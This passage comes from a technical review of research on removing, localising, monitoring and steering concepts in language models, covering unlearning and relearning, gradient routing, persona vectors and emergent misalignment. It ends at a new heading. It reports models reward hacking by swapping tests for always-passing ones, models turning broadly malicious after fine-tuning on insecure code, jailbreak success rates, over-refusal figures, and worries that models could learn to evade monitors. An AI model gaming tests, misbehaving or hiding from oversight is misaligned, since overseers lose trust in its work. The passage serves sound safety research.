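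The fourth explanation overlaps with the first. Practice with a format cannot supply a missing fact, so if the fact returns after such practice, it was still in the weights and losing the format had blocked access to it. A block can also make several copies of a fact inaccessible at once, so finding one does not show that the model had only one copy.

### Concepts that reappear after pruning

Early evidence that seemed to favour redundancy came from deleting neurons. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used small language models trained to label names in text as people, places or organisations. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, zeroed the weights of the top half, and retrained the models on the labelling task.

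In DistilBERT, a compact model from 2019, the deletion cut the F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy out of 1, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The concept also seemed to move. The last layer had held the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining a middle layer did. Neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to something similar before. One that had responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

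As a control, Lo and colleagues deleted a random half of the neurons in DistilGPT2, another small model. The score fell from 0.443 to 0.219 and recovered to 0.330 after two passes. The targeted deletion had lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, and it recovered fully after two passes. They interpret the contrast as a sign that models recover especially quickly from losing a concept. But the targeted deletion did much less damage in this model, so there was less to recover. The concept's apparent move to the remaining neurons may also come partly from the measure, which ranks neurons against each other. With the top half deleted, some of the remaining neurons would have ranked highly regardless of what they had learned.

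The retraining data also contained labelled place names, so the models could have relearned the concept from them. The experiment included no held-out facts that only a surviving copy could have supplied. The neurons' earlier responses to similar words fit the third explanation at least as well as the second, because a neuron that already responds to nationalities is well placed to learn to respond to places.

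### Neurons that hide the answer

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that block the removed answer. They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. A positive result means the neuron promotes the answer, and a negative result means the neuron suppresses it.

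If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. For most methods, though, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible for this growth "spurious unlearning neurons". They resemble the counterweights found in studies of self-repair, except that unlearning created them. With gradient difference, they appeared mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens to draw information from, so unlearning may have blocked access to a fact without erasing it.

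Another measurement supports the same conclusion. The researchers converted activations in the middle of the network into predictions and compared the right answer with a random wrong one. A model that knew nothing would favor the right answer half the time. After gradient difference, the predictions from some layers favored it only about 20% of the time. A model can avoid the right answer that reliably only if it still has information about which answer is right.

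To discourage hiding, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the gradient difference method. The penalty keeps negative influences from growing, so the method has to reduce the positive ones. They tested it on Llama-3.2 3B using facts about celebrities. The table gives accuracy on removed facts that were not in the retraining data. The model had answered all of these wrongly just after unlearning.

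| Unlearning method | Retrained on 10% of the removed facts | Retrained on 30% | Retrained on unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| Gradient difference with the penalty | 15% | 14% | 13% |

Each question had three options, so a model guessing at random would score about 33%. The first two columns show clear recovery for the three ordinary methods and none for the penalised one. The last column shows no recovery above chance for any of the four methods. In a second model, Qwen-2.5 3B, however, gradient ascent reached 64% after unrelated training.

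The penalty's success suggests that hiding is a large part of the problem, since the base method was otherwise the same. But an influence score is only an estimate. A more direct test would be to switch off the new suppressing neurons and check whether the answers come back without retraining.

### The form of the answer

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that direct test. It studied benign relearning, in which removed facts return after training on data that does not contain them. Earlier work had found that data on the same topic as the removed facts restored them best. But the data sets in that work differed in size, so the larger ones gave the model more training. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the amount of training, most of the advantage of same-topic data disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored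 about as much as text about Harry Potter.

The next experiment used invented authors to separate topic from format. The model had learned the authors' biographies and then unlearned ten of them. The test was whether, after retraining, it could again give an author's full name when asked for the author born in a certain city on a certain date. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions with the same wording as the test, but about different authors.

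After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored nothing, although its questions and answers contained the names the model had lost. Training on the second set, which contained none of those names, restored them quickly. The model could not have worked out invented names from other people's names, so the lost names must have stayed in the weights.

Unlearning seems to have suppressed the standard wording of the answer more than the name. Yoon and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each part, and the wording's probability fell faster. They also supplied the opening of the answer, up to the word before the name, and the unlearned model completed it with the correct name. The second result points specifically to a block, because the fact came back without any retraining.

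Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning removed most of the effect. The model then had no single wording to suppress, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names did not return. Models that had only learned to decline the questions stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned models did, but a few steps of retraining restored nearly all the names. The first explanation predicts this, because training a model to refuse is about as close to pure blocking as a method can get.

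Invented authors are an easy case because their biographies are uniformly worded and the model learned them in extra training. The researchers returned to Harry Potter to test knowledge from pretraining. Training on trivia about other fictional worlds, worded like the test questions, restored good answers. Training on a passage about Harry Potter that covered five of the ten answers had little effect. But another language model graded how well each response answered the question, so scores may have risen partly because the model had regained the habit of answering.

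### Changes that are harder to undo

Unlearning also tends to change the parts of a model's activations that retraining restores first. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and unlearning mostly changed these. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant components, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

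In a simplified model of training, the fraction of the change that retraining has undone along component k after n steps is

1 − exp(−b σₖ² n)

where σₖ² is the variance along the component and b is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 90% of the change along the first, it has undone only about 2% along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components of the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to stop aligning with their original directions. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the weight updates. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's split. The last column rescales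 the scores so that guessing (25%) is 0% and the original model's score (57.6%) is 100%.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Knowledge present after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 89% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

MCU made almost no difference to plain RMU here. In the last two rows, it reduced the gain from retraining from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that improvement came from the MCU version starting at a higher score. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared versions that had forgotten equally well. On cybersecurity questions, retraining raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it. A rival technique that makes unlearning less sensitive to small weight changes did slightly better than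 MCU, ending at 28.5%. On biology questions, retraining raised accuracy from about 23% to 29.6% without MCU and to 25.4% with it. MCU still helped in these comparisons, but less than the first one suggests.

These results are weak evidence of how many copies of a fact a model holds, because principal components are not copies of a fact. They also do not show whether MCU erases knowledge or blocks it in a way that this amount of retraining cannot reverse.

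### Resistance or collapse

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much each of 12 methods changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to three kinds of text: the hazardous subject, harmless material from the same field, and general text. A weight's sensitivity is its average squared gradient on that text. They then retrained 11 of the unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B by the same amount.

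| Effect of unlearning | Change on hazardous text | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Strong, without collapse | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| General collapse | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The first and last groups regained the least accuracy, but that does not make them the most secure, because the first had lost nothing that could return and the last had lost much of its general ability. RMU, in the middle group, regained 27 points. It was also the only method whose sensitivity changed more on the hazardous subject than on harmless material from the same field without collapsing the model, though the difference was small (7.1% against 6.0%).

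The same method can end up in different groups depending on how it is run. In this experiment, the model regained almost nothing after gradient ascent, which had made general text about a thousand times less predictable to it. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a gentler version kept most of the model's general knowledge, and further training raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 25.1% to 57.0%, almost the original score. Removed knowledge can also return after a model collapses. Deeb and Roger ran RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the removed dates.

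A relearning result therefore means little without a measure of the model's general accuracy. The versions of MLP Breaking with CIR preserved that accuracy, with MMLU scores within half a percentage point of the original 65.1%.

### How much of relearning comes from redundant storage

None of these experiments measured how much of the relearning comes from surviving copies, but the held-out tests set an upper limit on it. In the cybersecurity test of RMU, about 91% of the original knowledge was available after retraining on other facts, so nearly all of it had stayed somewhere in the weights. It could have been in its original location, in spare copies, or in both.

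The more direct evidence favours the view that the knowledge remains in its original location. The invented names came back when researchers supplied the start of the answer, and neurons that promoted a removed fact mostly kept doing so after unlearning. Networks spread information widely, so redundant storage may well exist, but it is not necessary to explain either finding or most of the fast return after methods such as RMU.

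Even a single-sourced hazardous feature can return with further training if the unlearning method leaves its source intact. Redundancy becomes the main obstacle only when the method erases what it targets. Selective gradient masking is designed to address both problems by training chosen knowledge into weights that the developer can later delete. It appears to slow relearning compared with RMU.

Researchers can best look for surviving copies in models where hiding is no longer the main problem, such as those unlearned with Yang and colleagues' penalty or with varied wording. If held-out facts still return in these models, a researcher could disable the suspected copies before retraining and check whether the facts return again. Retraining a filtered model in the same way would show how much of the return is ordinary learning.

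## Training a concept into one known location

A developer who wants to delete or monitor a concept in a trained network has to find it first, and the search may miss a copy. Some researchers therefore choose the location in advance and train the network to put the concept there. If this works, the developer knows which weights to delete or which direction to read, but still has to test separately whether the network also encodes the concept elsewhere.

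### Finding a fact and changing it

Finding where a model stores a concept may also be less useful than it seems. Methods for editing facts in language models rest partly on the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model.

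They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. Given "Paris is located in", they added noise to the representation of "Paris", which made "France" a much less likely answer. They then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back. Separately, they used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer, and tried this at nine layers.

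The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised that only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there.

Tracing added little partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

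The evidence suggests that an edit at one layer can override information about a fact from other layers. If so, a successful edit does not show that the edited layer held the fact, and the original fact may remain elsewhere in the model, as often happens after unlearning. The evidence covers short factual statements in two older models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

### Gradient routing

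In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, and each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form,

change in weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets the example update the weight as usual, and a mask of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. The network uses all its weights to make the prediction, and the mask only affects the update that follows.

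Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. To check whether the second half also held information about 0 to 4, they trained a new decoder to rebuild every digit from that half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. This separation takes deliberate training, because a network trained on only one group of digits normally encodes the other group well too.

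The researchers then trained a language model with 303 million parameters. In layers 6 to 18, they let predictions of the word "California" train only the weights that write to one chosen dimension of the residual stream. After training, adding a single number to that dimension steered the model towards writing about California. The words most closely aligned with the dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied this restriction only to "California".

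This spread to related words is useful when labels are incomplete, but it also means that deleting the dimension would probably damage the model's knowledge of Oregon.

### How unlabelled examples can reach the same place

Labels for dangerous text miss some of it, so if a developer deletes the labelled text before training, the dangerous text that remains still trains the whole network. Gradient routing keeps the labelled text in the training data. What the reserved weights learn from it may cause unlabelled text on the same subject to train mainly those weights too, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

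Suppose a toy network predicts Spanish words by adding the outputs of one reserved neuron and one ordinary neuron. Training changes each neuron's output weight in proportion to the prediction error times the neuron's activation. At first the error and both activations are 1, so an unlabelled Spanish sentence changes both weights by 1 unit.

Now suppose training on labelled Spanish has raised the reserved neuron's activation on Spanish to 3 and reduced the error to 0.2. The next unlabelled sentence changes the reserved weight by 0.6 and the ordinary weight by 0.2. The ordinary weight changes a fifth as much as before, and its share of the total change falls from a half to a quarter.

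These two effects can occur separately. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" only for the smaller share and calls the effect of the smaller error "inoculation".

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject they want to remove, then divide the training data into three groups.

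| Training text | Reserved parameters during the prediction | Reserved parameters change | Other parameters change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | On | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | Yes | Yes |
| Confidently labelled as ordinary | Off | No | Yes |

During training, the whole network processes text about the subject, so the reserved parameters can build on general knowledge stored elsewhere. The developer switches off the reserved parameters for some of the ordinary text so that the network learns to work without them. Otherwise, it might rely on them for ordinary text and lose general ability when the developer deletes them. After training, the developer removes the network's knowledge of the subject by setting the reserved parameters to zero.

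The original form of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. This also stopped the error signal from reaching weights further back, and still let text on the subject change some weights outside the reserved region. Selective masking computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the ordinary parameters.

The "one location" here is a set of weights spread across every layer, and it may contain many copies of the same fact. Zeroing the set removes all of them. But because there may be several copies, the method doesn't necessarily give a monitor a single direction to read.

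### Measuring leakage

For a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate an imperfect filter. They then measured how much Spanish the model still knew after deletion:

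leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on any text the filter misses.

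Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but the leakage figures may be somewhat too low. Deleting parameters can make some words extremely unlikely even if the model still has information about them. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests but not in the leakage test.

Ward and colleagues also checked whether absorption could explain the low leakage, by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each group of parameters relative to the group's size. Spanish mostly changed the reserved parameters, as expected under absorption. But Spanish and English changed the ordinary parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the updates alone cannot explain the low leakage. Exploratory tests with other small models did not show a strong separation. Ward and colleagues describe their own evidence for absorption as weak, so the low leakage is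 better established than its cause.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

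To compare the results, they converted each model's prediction error into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could match the result with 38% less training. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 38% | 5% |

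The penalty on biology was 99% for masking, compared with 95% and 96% for the filters. Masking therefore removed slightly more biology than the strict filter, and it also did less damage to related subjects.

The paper gives the penalty in general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The gap between masking and filtering is larger, because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the compute saved on biology.

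The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The model treated with the unlearning method RMU took only 50 steps, the one with the weak filter took 325, and those with the strict filter and selective masking each took 350.

Since the masked model took as long as the strictly filtered one, it probably had little hidden knowledge to recover. But some knowledge of biology seems to have survived, because the masked model at first improved faster than a weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge, before the two converged.

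Strict masking also limits how well the model learns the subject. Before deletion, the masked model had an 85% penalty on biology. This matters only if the developer also wants to offer the full version to trusted researchers. With a looser setting, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after, so the model learned biology better but the removal was less complete.

### Larger models and unwanted behaviours

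*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended gradient routing to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each subject. One model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Text on one of these subjects always trained that subject's module, but trained the shared weights only about half the time. Training the shared weights on more of this text makes the model better at the subject, but also makes the subject harder to remove from the model.

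Removing a module had nearly the same effect as training without that subject, at all sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The models also resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data, and much better than models that had gone through unlearning after training. But this relearning test was mild, because it used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with about 92 million tokens of biology in the Wikipedia test.

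Ward and colleagues applied routing to a behaviour, reward hacking, instead of a subject, and used models that were already pretrained. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by replacing a test of its code with one that always passes. They added two sets of neurons to every MLP. Examples that a detector flagged as cheating trained only one set, which they deleted afterwards.

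In the main experiment, with Qwen3-8B, the model cheated on up to 38% of tasks before the deletion and on almost none afterwards. Without routing, a model with the same added neurons still cheated on about 22% after one set was deleted. The detector recognised only one of three kinds of cheating. The other two didn't emerge during training, so the experiment could not show whether the reserved neurons would have absorbed them.

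A larger and more informative experiment used Qwen3-32B and a fixed set of coding examples. Half of the examples involved cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. The model trained with routing never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. Under the same prompt, a model trained only on the honest examples cheated on about 30% of tasks. This suggests that routing suppressed much more than the labelled cases, although the researchers trained only one model per method. Without that instruction, most methods produced little cheating, so the advantage of routing was less clear.

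Deleting the reserved neurons may also remove useful skills, because unflagged examples train both sets of neurons. The model can also keep cheating after the deletion if what the reserved neurons learn from flagged examples doesn't carry over to the forms of cheating that the detector misses.

### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Sparse Concept Anchoring shapes activations directly instead of masking updates. Fraser and Wielopolski tested it on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then rebuild it. They chose the first of these numbers as the location for red.

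The network scales each compressed vector z to length 1. Let v be the chosen direction for red and z₁ the first number in z. Besides the error in rebuilding colours, training then minimises several extra terms:

- attraction, for labelled red examples only: 1 − z·v
- separation, for every pair of examples: (z·z′)¹⁰⁰
- repulsion, for all examples: max(0, z·v) and z₁²

The attraction term is smallest when a red example points exactly along v. The separation term uses a high power, so it penalizes only near-duplicates. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 incur a penalty of about 0.37, while at 0.9 the penalty is almost zero. The repulsion term keeps other colours out of the reserved dimension.

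For red examples, attraction and repulsion conflict. Moving a red example from (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) lowers the attraction term from 0.4 to 0 but raises both repulsion terms to 1. The researchers therefore made repulsion strong early in training, to clear the first dimension, and later let attraction dominate so that red examples could align with it.

Training required about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 (0.09%), and the labels were deliberately unreliable. The table shows how much suppression and deletion each increased the error in rebuilding red and cyan. Suppression ablates v while the network runs, and deletion permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first dimension.

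| Training | Intervention | Added error on red | Added error on cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction without repulsion | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Attraction without repulsion | Deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Attraction with repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Attraction with repulsion | Deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with medium grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give an average error of one-third. Both interventions therefore removed most or all of the network's ability to reproduce red. Without repulsion, the network also used the first dimension for other colours, so deletion damaged cyan as much as red.

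The table shows the most selective networks from sets of 60 training runs. Across runs, the effect of suppression consistently followed how similar a colour was to red (R² = 0.95 ± 0.02). The effect of deletion was less predictable, even with repulsion (R² = 0.86 ± 0.15). A developer who could do only one large training run might get a less selective network than those in the table.

In September 2026, the anchoring project reported a first result in a transformer, a small model that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". The labels applied to whole equations and covered about 0.12% of the training lines. Attraction alone also pulled other colours towards the red direction, but adding repulsion restored the separation. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of that of unanchored models.

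At first, every token in an equation that began with "red" moved towards the anchor, including the plus sign. After the attraction term was changed to concentrate on the positions already closest to the anchor, most of the alignment moved to the word "red" itself.

This shows that training can put a readable concept in a chosen place in a transformer, but not that the model depends on that place, because the project had not yet tried suppressing or deleting the concept there. Later layers in a transformer can attend to the word "red" again or use a copy elsewhere in the residual stream, whereas all information in the colour networks has to pass through the four or five compressed numbers. Fraser and Wielopolski list this kind of bypass as an open question. z0u also plans to anchor an operation, such as addition, before moving on to language models. The leading candidate for anchoring there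 is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Does anchoring teach concealment?

Some critics worry that using a model's internal representations in training teaches the model to hide them. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* responds that anchoring only encourages the model to put a concept in a certain place. It does not penalise the model for representing the concept, and it might even help the model learn it. Anchoring therefore differs from training against a monitor, which rewards a model for avoiding detection.

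The reply is convincing for attraction, but less so for repulsion. Early in training, repulsion penalises every example for using the reserved direction, including red ones, so the network may first learn red elsewhere. None of the terms penalises a second copy of a concept, so a network could place a readable copy at the anchor and act on a different copy, even without any pressure to conceal. The deletion results make this unlikely in the colour networks, but nobody has tested it in a transformer.

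### Concentrating harmful concepts through reasoning

COCA (concept concentration) tries to gather a concept into a simpler representation without choosing the location in advance. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that models trained to refuse through small edits to their activations often still answer jailbreak prompts. They attribute this to a curved boundary between harmful and harmless requests, which a linear edit cannot follow.

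They solve this by changing the training responses. A second model rewrites each refusal so that it reasons about the request, names the concepts involved, and checks whether any are harmful before refusing. The researchers expected that training the model to name harmful concepts would lead it to represent them along fewer directions. They compared three kinds of training response, using a method that learns small changes to the outputs of attention heads. The table gives the average success rate across six kinds of jailbreak.

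| Training responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| Reasoning from safety guidelines | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| Reasoning that names harmful concepts (COCA) | 10.4% | 16.9% |

Most of the improvement came with either kind of reasoning. Naming the concepts added a smaller benefit, clearer in Llama than in Qwen. Over-refusal in Qwen also fell, from 32.8% with plain refusals to 21.2% with COCA. Replacing the specific concepts with one generic phrase made every kind of jailbreak succeed more often in Llama, so the details of the reasoning matter.

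The evidence that harmfulness now has one location is much weaker. A plot of activations in the middle of Llama shows harmful and harmless prompts further apart after COCA training, but this separation doesn't show that refusal depends on one direction. The written reasoning may add a second route to refusal, as in other models that reason before they answer. COCA also doesn't delete hazardous knowledge, because the model has to recognise a harmful concept to refuse.

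Yang and colleagues support their approach with a theorem about erasing concepts. They claim that any edit that makes activations statistically independent of harmfulness must distort the activations more than replacing them all with their average would. They conclude that no edit can perfectly erase a nonlinear concept while preserving harmless information.

This claim is too strong. Suppose again that two neurons each take the value 1 or −1, that all four combinations are equally common, and that a request is harmful exactly when the values match. Setting the second neuron to zero removes all information about harmfulness, because the first is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whether or not the request is harmful. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), which also destroys the first neuron's information. The proof wrongly assumes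 that an edited activation that is independent of harmfulness must be constant within each class.

The narrower point still holds because LEACE would remove nothing in this example. Training that makes a concept more linear could therefore make linear erasure more complete, even though perfect nonlinear erasure is sometimes possible.

### Harder concepts and knowledge in the prompt

Spanish, biology and the colour red are easier to label than most safety-relevant concepts. A classifier can recognise a biology article by its subject, but deceptive passages can be about anything and often look like honest ones. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that anchoring concepts with more complex structure may need a larger share of labels. Reward hacking is closer to a real safety problem, but the detectors in those experiments used simple rules or labels from a finished data set.

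Biology made up 3.7% of the training text in the Wikipedia test, probably a far larger share than dangerous material would, so the method had more examples to learn from than it might with a real hazard. The models were too small for direct tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well they predicted text. Predictions of biology text got worse across many words rather than failing badly on a few, which makes it more likely that real knowledge was gone. But this doesn't show whether a larger model could carry out a dangerous task.

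Leakage also matters more if a model needs few examples to learn something dangerous. At a leakage of 0.01, missed text totaling 100 million tokens would have the effect of 1 million tokens in ordinary training. That might be too little to learn a language, but enough to learn a short recipe.

Even complete deletion removes only what the network has stored. Someone could paste a virology paper into the prompt, and the model could still read it, reason about it and answer questions. Shilov and colleagues expect selective masking to share this weakness with data filtering, but did not test it. A developer who removes the only copy of a hazardous subject from the weights may therefore still need to control what users can give the model.

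## Monitoring and steering from one location

A developer needs to know a feature's location every time the model runs to monitor or steer it, but only once to delete it. If the feature depends on one direction, the developer can calibrate one probe, log one number per answer, adjust one control and check one place after retraining. Five redundant copies might need five probes, and turning down one copy could change nothing while the other four still worked.

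This argument assumes that steering works where a probe reads the feature, that the control leaves other behaviour unchanged, and that retraining doesn't move the direction. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven.

### Persona vectors

The most developed example of a single control comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), who worked with Anthropic on *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. The researchers needed only the trait's name and a short description to find one:

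1. A language model writes five pairs of opposed instructions (such as "flatter the user" and "give honest feedback"), 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The other half are kept for testing.
3. A separate model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that did not follow their instruction.
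4. The researchers average the activations over each answer's tokens, then subtract the mean for answers without the trait from the mean for answers with it.

This gives one vector per layer. The researchers steered with each vector and kept the layer where it had the most effect, so they chose the location for steering as well as for monitoring. They ran the main tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

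For monitoring, they projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector. Across prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait to different degrees, this projection correlated with the trait score of the answer that followed (r = 0.75 to 0.83). Most of the correlation came from the large differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type. A developer could therefore use the projection to notice that someone has told a model to be malicious, but it is less reliable for subtle changes.

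The vectors also tracked changes in traits after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data that displayed a trait openly and on data that was merely flawed, such as wrong answers to maths problems, and measured how far the average activation moved along the original model's vector. This shift correlated strongly with the fine-tuned models' trait scores (r = 0.76 to 0.97). But the vectors for other traits also predicted the scores, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so a shift along the malice vector does not by itself show that malice changed.

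### Steering during training

A developer who finds that retraining has made a model sycophantic can subtract the sycophancy vector whenever the model runs. In experiments, this method reduced the targeted traits, but strong steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. *Persona Vectors* proposes preventive steering instead, which adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

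A small example shows why adding a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning sycophancy. Suppose a model's activations have a reading of 1 along the vector, and the fine-tuning data would be easiest to predict at a reading of 5. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply the missing 4. If the researcher adds 4 at every step, fine-tuning no longer moves the weights in that direction, and the reading returns to 1 when the researcher stops adding it. If the researcher adds only 3, the weights change to supply the remaining 1.

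In the experiments, preventive steering limited the growth of the traits and preserved MMLU accuracy better than subtracting the vector after training. Steering at several layers suppressed the traits more fully than steering at one. Training can evidently strengthen a trait through more than one layer, so a trait represented by a single direction can't necessarily be controlled from a single layer.

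Researchers can also use the same vectors to screen data before training. The researchers compared the activations for each training answer with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The further the training answers' activations lay along a persona vector relative to the model's own, the more the trait tended to grow after training on that data.

### A shared direction behind broad misbehaviour

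Retraining can also damage a model's character in ways its developer did not think to check. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. If every narrow data set produced it through a different mechanism, a developer would need a new control for each one.

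In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a misalignment direction shared by different fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B. They made the model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it with only nine rank-1 adapters, small additions to the weights that each read one direction and write one direction. They then subtracted the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers, and ablated the resulting direction in other fine-tuned versions. This removed much of the misalignment, even from versions with far larger adapters and different training data.

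The shared direction accounted for only part of the misalignment. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, while two specialised in the subject of the training data. If a model was trained on bad medical advice, a developer who controls only the shared direction might stop it from praising tyrants but not from giving bad medical advice.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports a similar result in GPT-4o. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature also gave early warning of misalignment,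 since it was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong and the main behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

The toxic persona was the strongest of several controls, and some of the others related to sarcasm, so the result supports a dominant control more than a unique one. The transfer is also limited, because the fine-tuned models in each study inherited their directions from the same original model. A vector from Qwen cannot be added to GPT-4o because the two models' activations have different coordinates.

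### Single controls in Claude

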